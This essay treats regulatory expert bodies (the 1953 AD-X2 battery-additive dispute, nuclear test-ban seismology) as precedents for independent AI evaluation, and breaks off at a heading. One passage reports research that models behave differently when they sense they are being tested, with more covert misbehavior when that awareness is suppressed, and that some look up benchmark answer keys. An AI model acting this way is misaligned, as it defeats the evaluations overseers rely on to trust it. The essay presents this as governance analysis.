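# Expert bodies that served regulators: boundary organizations and regulatory science as precedents for technical AI governance

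## Why regulators need experts who are both trusted and useful

Governments regulate many things that their own officials cannot measure. Ministers setting a limit on soot in city air need people who can count the particles and trace their effect on the lungs, and diplomats negotiating a ban on nuclear tests need people who can tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Government laboratories, committees of outside scientists, statistical offices and research institutes with joint public and private funding all supply such knowledge. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models.

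Experts who advise regulators have two audiences. Their colleagues want careful methods and a full account of the uncertainty, however long that takes, while officials want a specific question answered by a deadline. An expert who attends the ministry's meetings and knows which options are open can give a far more usable answer than one who publishes in a journal two years later. But that closeness also makes it easier for opponents of the decision to say that the expert found what the ministry wanted.

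Lemos and Kirchhoff warn in *Boundary Organizations* that politics may distort the science and that science may dominate choices that belong to politics. Overreach by scientists can be hard to spot. A toxicologist can estimate how many extra illnesses a given exposure will cause, but measurements can't determine how many a society should accept.

### Technical AI governance

The work that officials need from specialists on AI is called technical AI governance. It includes testing, measurement and verification that support rules and decisions about AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it by purpose from AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems safer. Technical AI governance helps the people who govern AI by showing where a rule is needed, informing the choice between rules, or making a rule enforceable. The paper sorts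 this work into six capacities: assessing systems, gaining access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning principles into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry as a whole. By July 2026 the field had reached its second dedicated workshop at a major machine-learning conference, where *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) used the same six capacities to show how little testing covers AI in foreign-policy work.

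One typical task is to test a model after a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has trained it and before its release. Testers give the model problems such as finding flaws in software, or write prompts meant to get around its safeguards. Another task is to measure the computing power used to train a model, because some laws use that amount to decide which models face stricter duties.

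A third task is to check what a developer claims about itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this for a report by the developer Anthropic on the risks of automating AI research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence that outsiders could not see, and readers or officials would have to trust METR on those conclusions.

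### What rules demand and what tools can measure

Lawmakers have written several of these tasks into rules before anyone could carry them out reliably. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research and found that tools were missing or immature in all four areas it examined: training data, computing power, models and their outputs.

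The EU's AI Act, for example, requires data with suitable statistical properties and attention to possible bias, but researchers had not agreed on a definition of fairness to test against. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the developer must then notify the European Commission. In 2024 no method existed to verify that a large model was in training, so a regulator would have depended on the developer's word. Both the Act and a US executive order of October 2023 dealt with testing for dangerous capabilities, but no tests yet existed for a wide range of risks.

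Reuel and colleagues found a shortage of people as well as tools. They cite US figures from 2017 showing that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 percent went to private firms. As a warning, they point to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose engineers did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was treated as low-risk and did not receive closer scrutiny. Other failures contributed, including industry pressure, but a regulator that does not understand the technology can do little to resist such pressure.

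The measurement of computing power has made clear progress since 2024. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with about 98 percent accuracy from readings that chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw, though accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) showed in a laboratory test on a single chip that electric current could reveal whether the chip was doing only its declared work, provided that nobody had corrupted the reference recording. An inspection regime would need much more, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between the checks that cloud companies already use and checks that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips as substantial but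 narrowing. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the US order that had required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a rule that such tools might have supported.

Progress in testing the models themselves is harder to judge, because models have begun to react to being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI auditing as developing but still immature. It reports that Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, examined a version of Anthropic's model Claude. Because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo concluded that the results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it really pursues the goals its developers intend.

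*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experimental evidence that models behave differently when they are aware that they are being tested. When researchers from OpenAI and Apollo suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert misbehavior increased, and when they introduced reasoning about being in a test, it decreased. A simpler failure occurs when a model recognizes a published test and looks up the answer key, so its score partly measures its skill at searching the web.

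Some tests are missing altogether. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered the abilities most relevant to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication. An official who asks for a standard score on these abilities will therefore not find one, though other kinds of tests may examine them. Legal language is also still hard to fit to the technology. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) lists seven technical gaps in applying Articles 8 to 15 of the EU Act to generative systems, which may, for instance, give different answers to the same input.

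Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California followed in September with a scheme for designating independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria, but it does not require developers to use one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and observes that neither the standards nor the institutions for establishing an evaluator's competence or a method's validity exist yet. Auditors in Illinois will have to work with whatever methods they have when the audits begin.

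### Six terms and a beach

Scholars who study expert bodies have terms for these difficulties, which a local decision can illustrate. Suppose a storm has washed sewage toward a town's beach just before a holiday weekend. The council must decide by noon on Friday whether people may swim, and it asks a laboratory to count the bacteria in the water.

The town's laboratory is doing regulatory science, which is science done to inform a regulatory decision, often to a deadline and before the evidence is complete. A university microbiologist interested in the same bay might take samples for two summers, while the laboratory has only two days and a dozen bottles.

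On Friday the head of the laboratory hands over the count and says the council must decide whether to close the beach. A hotel owner objects that the limit she used reflects somebody's choice about how many sick swimmers to tolerate. Both are doing boundary work, which means drawing and defending a line between what counts as science and what does not. Once everyone accepts a judgment as scientific, the councillors no longer feel free to make it themselves. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepts that no unbridgeable gap separates science from the rest of life, but warns that a line people can move so freely may threaten important values and interests.

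The quarrel returns every summer, so the town sets up a permanent water office. University microbiologists review its methods, and the council approves its budget and decides which questions it must answer. The office is now a boundary organization, a body that works between science and politics and is accountable to both. *Report of the workshop on boundary organizations in environmental policy and science* (Guston et al., 2000) includes this dual accountability in its definition, under which such bodies get their incentives from both sides and produce something for each.

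The office's count has credibility if technical experts accept it as sound, which here means that other microbiologists would have handled the bottles in much the same way. It has relevance (some of the literature says "salience") if it answers the council's question in time to be used. Even a flawless count is irrelevant if it arrives on Monday or comes from the harbor a mile away. The count has legitimacy if those affected see the process as fair and open to their concerns. The hotel owner may hate the result but still agree that she knew beforehand where the samples would come from and had a chance to object.

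Strengthening one quality can weaken another. A second round of samples would make the count more credible, but the results might miss the noon deadline. Letting hotel owners help choose the sampling points might gain their trust but lose that of the microbiologists.

Writers on AI also do boundary work. The *Singapore Consensus* describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but the same note then arranges its research priorities by policy area for funders and standard setters. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by independent experts, makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Such disclaimers protect the authors' credibility, but they leave someone else to turn the evidence into a decision, the step where officials tend to want the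 most help.

### Six questions for comparing expert bodies

We can compare bodies as different as a network of seismometers and a statistical office by asking the same questions about each: who appoints the experts, who pays, who holds the data, who gives the final verdict, what the law protects, and what happened when the body came under pressure. For frontier AI testing in 2026, the answer to several of these questions is "the developer". Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

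An evaluator's independence depends on more than who hires them. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Many of these people share friends and professional circles, and have similar ideas about which risks matter. Even an evaluator with no obligations to a developer may have learned what to look for from the people whose work they are reviewing.

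The way experts are paid can lead to capture, the control of a public body's work by those it is meant to oversee or by another outside interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try the next. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want to prevent this by barring AI companies from owning evaluators and barring any payment that depends on the findings.

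An evaluator needs more than money to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to design a test from control over the models, computing power and funds needed to run it. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who could design tests but did not control these resources were at most partially independent. They saw a similar division in a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, where Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing but no record shows them running the models. Twelve projects is a small sample, but it is plain that anyone who can stop a test has some influence over its results.

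Access to data also brings back the problem of evaluators getting too close to the companies they assess. Most outside evaluators had never seen a developer's live internal systems until METR piloted the first such assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside the company because some of the worst risks arise while it is still using a model internally, so a test of the finished product comes too late. In October Anthropic began to give a METR team access like that of its employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues think the same kind of embedded arrangement could lead to capture. Both views can be correct, since an evaluator working inside the company will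 learn more but will also find it harder to stay independent.

The final verdict may be a published finding, a recommendation or a binding decision, and an expert body can fully control one of these without having any say in another. For example, METR will publish the results of its assessments of Anthropic, but publication does not give it the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, but warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

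Laws can protect an expert's job, guarantee the right to see data, keep a company's information confidential, or shield the expert from lawsuits. AI evaluators have little such protection so far. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test models on their own initiative risk losing access or facing legal threats. A discussion draft in the US Congress would shield licensed verification organizations from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. Without legal protection, evaluators depend on companies' promises. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators in September 2026, and the company signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the pledge.

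Charters and contracts are least informative about how an expert body holds up under pressure, because almost any arrangement works while the findings suit everyone. The useful evidence comes from disputes in which a result threatens a product, a budget or a treaty, and somebody with power over the experts wants it changed. Embedded AI evaluators have had only months to encounter such disputes, although Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what the evaluators may publish. Older expert bodies have faced these disputes repeatedly, and some of those bodies have lost them.

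## The battery-additive dispute at the National Bureau of Standards, 1953

In March 1953 the US Commerce Department forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) after a long quarrel over a powder for car batteries. The Bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), maintained the country's standards of measurement and did extensive defense research. It also tested products for other agencies, including two that pursued dishonest sellers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policed advertising, and the Post Office could stop a company's mail for fraud. Tests for such agencies cost about $25,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history.

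The Bureau had no regulatory power, and its testing policy was meant to keep it out of commercial disputes. With rare exceptions, it tested brand-name products only when another government agency asked, and that agency owned the results. The Bureau did not publicly endorse or condemn brands.

### How the Bureau came to test AD-X2

A car battery of the time held plates of lead and lead dioxide in dilute sulfuric acid. As the battery discharges, both plates turn to lead sulfate, and charging reverses the change. If the battery stands discharged for months, the sulfate grows into hard crystals, and the battery gives little current and is hard to recharge. Mechanics call such a battery "sulfated". Slow charging over several cycles can revive it without any additive, so a customer who adds a powder and then charges the battery slowly can't tell whether the powder or the charging helped.

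By 1931 the Bureau had heard of more than a hundred powders and liquids that supposedly revived batteries. It answered the many inquiries about them with a circular, *Battery Compounds and Solutions* (1931), which dismissed the products as a class and named no brand. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling the battery additive AD-X2 with the help of Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist and coauthor of a standard textbook. The Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was about 47 percent magnesium sulfate and 43 percent sodium sulfate, and most of the rest was water. The two sulfates were partly dried Epsom and Glauber's salts, which the Bureau had long considered useless in batteries.

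Ritchie complained that the Bureau had condemned his product without trying it. A local business association and a California senator asked for a test in December 1948, and the Bureau refused, citing its policy and the product's familiar ingredients. A few weeks later George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, quietly added AD-X2 to tests he was already doing for the FTC. He found no benefit and told nobody outside the Bureau. When the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, asked him to test the powder in June 1949, he replied that Bureau policy was against such tests.

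The FTC formally requested a test in March 1950. That summer the Bureau departed from its policy and let the National Better Business Bureau name AD-X2 in publishing the finding that the additive had shown no benefit. The group sent out 50,000 copies. A fuller circular followed in January 1951, with the brands identified only by code, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during that year.

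Ritchie then asked his distributors to write to their senators. Between July and December 1951, 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau about the additive. The senators passed the Bureau's answers back to the distributors, who forwarded them to Ritchie, letting him see how the staff were thinking.

### The test of June 1952

Allen Astin, a physicist who became acting director that autumn, hoped to settle the matter with a procedure that Ritchie had written and called the "suicide test", a long charge followed by a very heavy discharge. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), the staff used only batteries that had sulfated on the shelf and that Ritchie approved. They put AD-X2 in half of them, left the other half untreated as controls, and charged and discharged both groups in the same way.

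Astin's terms called for choosing the cells to treat at random, by a method from the Bureau's statisticians. By agreement with Ritchie, part of the test stayed closer to his own plan, which was to treat either all the cells in a battery or none. Only Astin held the code identifying the treated cells, so the staff who took the readings did not know which ones contained the powder. This blinding was slightly imperfect, because the powder made the acid a little denser and the staff measured density. But density already varied among the untreated cells by more than the powder added, so one reading would have been a poor guide to whether a cell had been treated.

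Astin also tried to agree with Ritchie, before the test, on what its result would mean. In a letter of May 23, 1952, which the National Bureau of Standards later reprinted, he wrote that the Bureau would change its position if the test showed the powder was useful, and that he would expect Ritchie to concede if it did not. Ritchie replied by saying what the Bureau should do if the powder succeeded, including withdrawing its circular, but he made no promise about what he would do if it failed.

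The two men also disagreed about how to adjust the acid. Ritchie wanted staff to draw off acid and add water whenever the specific gravity (density compared with water) rose above 1.280. Since AD-X2 itself raised the density, treated cells would reach that limit sooner and lose more acid, making the comparison unfair. Astin thought they had agreed, a few days before the test, to raise the limit to 1.325 and adjust every cell in a charging line together, but nobody put this in writing.

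After the charge, Bureau scientists, experts from other agencies and Ritchie's own party inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell the two groups apart. The electrical readings also showed no clear benefit from treatment. In the Bureau's figures for sulfated truck and tractor batteries, eleven treated ones delivered an average of 208.3 watt-hours after a full charge and eleven untreated ones 205.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among old car batteries, 27 treated cells gave 171.8 watt-hours over three discharges and 27 untreated cells 185.2. The Bureau also concluded that AD-X2 did slight harm under heavy loads, but that conclusion is less secure because its statisticians saw no need to test differences that favored the untreated batteries.

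No test can rule out a benefit under every possible condition, and Ritchie used this in his defense. But he had advertised that his additive would restore about 70 percent of discarded sulfated batteries, and an effect that large should have been easy to detect. He rejected the result, calling the change in the acid limit a "ruinous deviation" and listing nine other deviations. His representative had watched the whole test, and according to the Bureau, Ritchie never asked to stop it.

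### Why MIT seemed to disagree

Ritchie found an ally in Blake O'Connor, a staff member of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, which could hold hearings but not write legislation. O'Connor asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. Harold Weber, a professor there who had already experimented with AD-X2, led the work. The Bureau declined to take part because it thought Ritchie's side would then more readily accept an unfavorable result.

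Weber's team reported in December 1952 that AD-X2 did change the behavior of batteries. Two days after the report arrived, the committee issued a press release with an analysis by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had consulted for Ritchie and now advised the committee. Laidler wrote that the tests completely supported the manufacturer's claims. The release left out a comment by James Beattie, a member of the MIT team, who could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. MIT's provost had also written that the group had reached no definitive conclusion about the product's commercial value. But newspapers could now report that two eminent laboratories appeared to contradict each other.

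The MIT team had used very weak acid, found only in a battery that is nearly flat. When the Bureau repeated the experiments, it confirmed only one of eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. Its own further tests showed a slight gain in output when the acid was very weak and the discharge slow. The gain disappeared in acid of normal strength and at the high currents needed to start an engine, so MIT's results had little relevance to a motorist even where they were correct. A plain mixture of the two salts behaved like AD-X2, which counted against Laidler's suggestion that some trace impurity made the product special.

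### Weeks's case against the Bureau

In February 1953, after a hearing that Ritchie chose not to take part in, the Post Office began returning his mail to senders marked "Fraudulent". Dwight Eisenhower had just become president on a pro-business platform. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, asked for relief for Ritchie, and the postmaster general suspended the order to return the mail after three days. Weeks had heard of AD-X2 during his business career. A company where he was a director had bought a $1,300 replacement battery, but the old one revived after treatment with AD-X2 and ran for another thirteen months.

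Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, investigated the Bureau, working closely with Ritchie, and recommended Astin's removal. Astin had tried to see Weeks and had proposed in writing that the National Academy of Sciences review the battery work, but he got no answer. On March 24 Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

A week later Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee. He said he was no scientist and did not want to overrule a laboratory, but thought the Bureau had not been objective enough because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place". Many customers had bought AD-X2 repeatedly with their own money, and he thought their judgment should count. He also objected that the Bureau's findings could lead the FTC to stop a company's advertising and the Post Office to cut off its mail, even though the Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor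 to condemn products. A large firm could hire experts to fight back, he argued, but a small one might have to close even if the Bureau was wrong.

The second argument had some merit. The Bureau had judged AD-X2 by its ingredients before testing it, kept its first test quiet, and then made an exception to its policy so that others could publish a finding against one brand. Vinal had asked the National Better Business Bureau whether a new circular was desirable. Battery manufacturers, who worried about competition from cheap reconditioned batteries, had also urged the FTC to act. After Laidler criticized the Bureau's work, an associate director wrote to the head of Laidler's university department about the disagreement. All this damaged the Bureau's legitimacy with a small manufacturer, but it did not affect the results of the blinded test.

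In June, when Astin testified to the committee for about eight hours, Senator Homer Ferguson returned to the question of power and suggested that the Bureau was in effect regulating through the agencies it advised. Astin answered that "we are a fact finding organization" and that the agencies did the regulating. He was legally right, though his staff's findings supplied the scientific case against Ritchie.

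The appeal to customers' experience was weaker because almost none of them had an untreated battery for comparison. Astin told the senators that a fleet owner could get useful data by treating half his batteries and using them all the same way. The Army had done a field test on 200 batteries, with untreated ones for comparison, and found no benefit, but Ritchie objected that it had not followed his instructions. Those instructions called for cleaning the terminals and charging slowly, which probably explains why many users were satisfied. Bureau scientists had thought of such explanations, but according to Martin (2025) in *Political currents*, Astin would testify only to what he knew for certain. The committee's chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking how so many experienced businessmen could be fools, and never got an answer that satisfied him.

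### Astin's return

About 300 newspapers reported the dismissal on the morning of Weeks's testimony. That day a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned its current president, Enrico Fermi, to ask for a response, and other scientific societies soon protested as well. History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that on April 3 Bureau employees found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. About 400 employees threatened to leave. Defense research made up 85 percent of the Bureau's work, and the head of its weapons programs warned that losing staff could set back the country's work on guided missiles.

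Weeks also needed the scientists' help, because he had promised the Senate an expert study of the Bureau and wanted the National Academy to examine its battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organize that review unless Astin stayed in the meantime. On April 17, a day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him temporarily. Weeks later asked the Bureau's Visiting Committee, the outside scientists who by law reviewed its work each year, to propose candidates for director. The committee unanimously proposed Astin, and on August 21 Weeks announced that he would remain.

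The Academy's verdict on the batteries came only on October 30, so it cannot have saved his job. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the reviewers, who included prominent statisticians, called the Bureau's testing "excellent" and its data adequate to show that AD-X2 was "without merit". The appendices to the Bureau's report gave them more than 600 pages to check, from the correspondence with Ritchie to the temperature of each cell. At the reviewers' request, the Bureau also finally ran a controlled trial in ordinary use, treating three of six cells in its own power supply and putting all six back into service. Ten and a half years later, the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones, though six cells is a very small sample.

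### What protected the Bureau

The documented method let outside scientists defend the Bureau's findings with confidence, and the review made it hard to dismiss their support as mere loyalty. But neither the method nor the review persuaded the politicians. Martin argues that the scientists' victory was political and institutional rather than factual, and the order of events supports this. Weeks gave way when the Academy withheld its help and the staff threatened to leave. A small laboratory that tested only household goods would have had much less bargaining power.

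Astin had little legal protection as director. He served at the president's pleasure, civil service rules did not cover him, and only custom had protected earlier directors when administrations changed. (The head of the US government's AI testing center was also dismissed, in 2026.) The Bureau's publications were also at risk. The Commerce Department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn every copy of its 1951 circular, but they eventually agreed to lock the copies away instead. A staff photographer copied the underlying data in case it disappeared. NIST found no sign that the department ever lifted its ban on the circular.

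The law also did not require regulators to accept the findings. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953, citing conflicting scientific testimony and a lack of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive. After 103 sessions of hearings, an FTC examiner ruled in 1955 that users' testimony counterbalanced the laboratory evidence, and the commission dropped its complaint the next year. It acted against Ritchie only in 1960, after he advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government. The Bureau kept its credibility among scientists, but the agencies that had asked for its tests let the product stay on the market.

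### Product testing after the dispute

Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the wider study that Weeks had promised. It recommended dividing responsibility for commercial tests between the secretary and the director, so that the Bureau could keep to technical questions. It also proposed that scientific and engineering societies appoint committees to review each of the Bureau's divisions every year. The Bureau quickly adopted these reviews. Outside scrutiny did not, however, prevent NIST from publishing a compromised cryptographic standard in 2006. In September 1953, also on Kelly's advice, the government moved four weapons divisions to the military. Their 2,000 staff included many of the employees whose threat to leave had most worried officials in Washington.

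The Bureau tested its last battery additive in 1957 and eventually stopped testing commercial products altogether. This spared it further fights with manufacturers but ended a service that the FTC and the Post Office had used for decades.

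## Seismologists and limits on nuclear tests, 1958 to 1990

The seismologists who advised governments on limiting nuclear tests had to judge explosions deep underground, often thousands of kilometers away, in a country that kept the details secret. Allen Astin's staff, by contrast, could take apart the batteries they had tested. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958, the Western governments in particular wanted proof that they could detect violations. Much depended on the detection threshold, the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably find.

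### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion vaporizes the rock around it and sends out a shock wave. The shock crushes nearby rock and weakens as it spreads, until it only squeezes the rock, which springs back. Beyond that point, it continues as seismic waves like those of an earthquake. The fastest are compressional waves, or P waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. Shear waves shake the rock sideways and arrive later. Both kinds pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves are slower, travel along the ground, and have crests tens of kilometers apart.

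Stations at different distances receive the P wave at different times. From four or more arrival times, analysts can work out an event's location and depth, which are enough to rule out a nuclear test in most cases. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a bomb or in an implausible place. The deepest nuclear tests were at about 2.5 kilometers. If analysts could confidently place an event below 15 kilometers, it had to be an earthquake.

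For shallow events on land, the first motion of the ground can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground should first move away from it at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and toward it in others. A clear first movement toward the source therefore points to an earthquake. First movement away from the source at every station does not prove there was an explosion, because the stations may all lie in directions where an earthquake pushed the ground outward.

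For shallow events, the most robust way to tell explosions from earthquakes is to compare two measures of size. Seismologists calculate body-wave magnitude from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so a wave ten times as large raises the magnitude by one. An explosion is compact and sudden, so it produces strong short-period waves, while an earthquake breaks a much larger area of rock and puts more of its energy into long-period waves. Among events with the same body-wave magnitude, explosions therefore tend to have a lower surface-wave magnitude.

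All these methods get harder to use as events get smaller. Wind, surf and traffic shake the ground constantly and can hide both the first motion and the surface waves. Stations outside the Soviet Union had trouble picking up surface waves from events below about magnitude 4.5. There are also far more small events to sort through. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Soviet land had about 180 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 and 1,400 above magnitude 3.

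Mines and quarries also set off explosions, which push outward just as a bomb does. Miners usually fire many small charges a fraction of a second apart, and Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, found that typical industrial blasts were 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than a well-buried single charge of the same total size. But a few large blasts were nearly as strong as such a charge, and those could still be mistaken for a small nuclear test.

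Detecting an explosion was easier than showing that it was nuclear. In 1985 a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometers away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the background noise. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.) The second task limited monitoring, because seismologists had to show that even such a small event was a nuclear explosion, including when somebody had tried to disguise it.

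### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries, four Western and four from the Soviet bloc, met in Geneva on July 1, 1958, to study whether a control system could detect violations of a test ban. They soon agreed about explosions in the air and at sea, which can be detected by sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. For a deep underground test that released no debris, they could rely only on seismic waves.

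They also had only one such nuclear test to learn from, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957 called Rainier, and even its records were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, had announced that the signals could be detected no more than 400 kilometers away. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), knowledgeable scientists protested, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometers because of a record from Alaska. The Alaskan record was weak evidence, since it showed many other signals of similar size within 24 hours.

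The conference produced a plan for 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. Between 100 and 110 would be on continents and the rest on islands. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes the other equipment, which included instruments for detecting sound waves in air and water and devices for collecting debris on the ground and by aircraft.

The experts claimed that this network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. By the CIA's account, it would also locate them to within about five miles. At one kiloton, it would identify only a small share of events. Inspectors would have to look into the unidentified events above five kilotons, which the Soviet experts expected to number about 20 a year and the Americans about 100. This technical estimate was politically sensitive because each unidentified event on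 Soviet territory might bring foreign inspectors there.

The conference closed on August 21 with an agreed report that called a workable control system technically feasible. The next day President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from October 31, the day treaty negotiations were to begin.

### How the agreement came apart

Before the suspension began, the United States ran another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. These gave weaker signals for their size than the experts had inferred from Rainier. A five-kiloton test would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than they had assumed, and smaller earthquakes are more common. The first motion was also harder to read. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the Western experts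 in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier.

The White House published a panel's conclusions on January 5, 1959. The revision was scientifically reasonable, since a worldwide network should not be based on data from one small explosion. But the Soviet government had accepted the August report as the basis for a treaty and refused to reopen it. In its view, the United States had agreed to a set of numbers, gathered new data alone at its own test site, and then argued for more inspections. The revision hurt the legitimacy of the process, though it may have improved the experts' credibility.

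A second difficulty came from theory. Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, which they called decoupling. In an ordinary test the bomb sits in a tight hole, and the blast drives the surrounding rock outward and breaks it. In a large cavity the pressure spreads over a much bigger wall. If the pressure on the wall stays low enough, the rock springs back without breaking, and far weaker waves travel outward. In theory, decoupling could weaken the waves by a factor of about 300, which would have made a 300-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test.

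No one had tried this with a nuclear bomb, and a cavity for 300 kilotons was never practical. The Office of Technology Assessment later judged that decoupling was not credible above ten kilotons, because nobody could secretly dig a large and strong enough hole, and because even the muffled signal would probably be detected. It estimated that decoupling weakened low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70 but high-frequency waves by only 7 to 10, which gave seismologists a reason to record higher frequencies. Decoupling was a real threat at a few kilotons, especially if the country testing the bomb passed off the remaining signal as a mining blast.

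In 1959 the theory made the experts' five-kiloton threshold very hard to defend, because they had not allowed for muffling on this scale. Technical talks late that year ended without agreement, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. In 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground testing continued, and the Geneva network was never built. Console thinks, based on the record of other networks, that it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The experts' equipment might have worked better than their critics expected, but it would not have settled the argument about cavities.

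### Vela Uniform and the worldwide network

The agreement's failure led to a large increase in funding for seismology. In the winter of 1958–59 the president's science adviser had appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to restore the capability that the Geneva system had seemed to promise. The panel called for a large research program, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began one under the name Vela Uniform. Seismology had been a small academic field with few jobs and an assortment of homemade or aging instruments. Vela Uniform paid for new sensors, large arrays, computers and university research on a scale new to the field.

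It also paid for experiments with nuclear explosives. In 1964 the United States fired a 5.3-kiloton device in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later it set off a 0.38-kiloton device in the cavity left by the first. The second explosion's signal was about 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary test of the same size. The experiment confirmed that decoupling worked, but it reduced the signal by much less than the theory had allowed.

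As another part of the program, the United States began in 1961 to install identical sets of seismographs at about 120 stations in some 60 countries, forming the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Seismologists could now compare the size and first motion of waves at different stations without correcting for differences between instruments. Researchers anywhere could order copies of the records. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used them in the 1960s to show how the sea floor slips along faults in the mid-ocean ridges, which was important evidence for plate tectonics.

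Military funding on this scale made the field somewhat dependent on the Defense Department, and much of the work followed the department's interests. But the program also trained people and produced open data that the department did not control. When US officials later accused the Soviet Union of cheating, Sykes was among those who checked the charge, using seismic magnitudes from public bulletins.

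By 1969, seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, had agreed that tests of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere in the world. An international group of experts began planning a shared monitoring network in 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union had meanwhile reached a separate agreement that required a different measurement.

### The 150-kiloton limit

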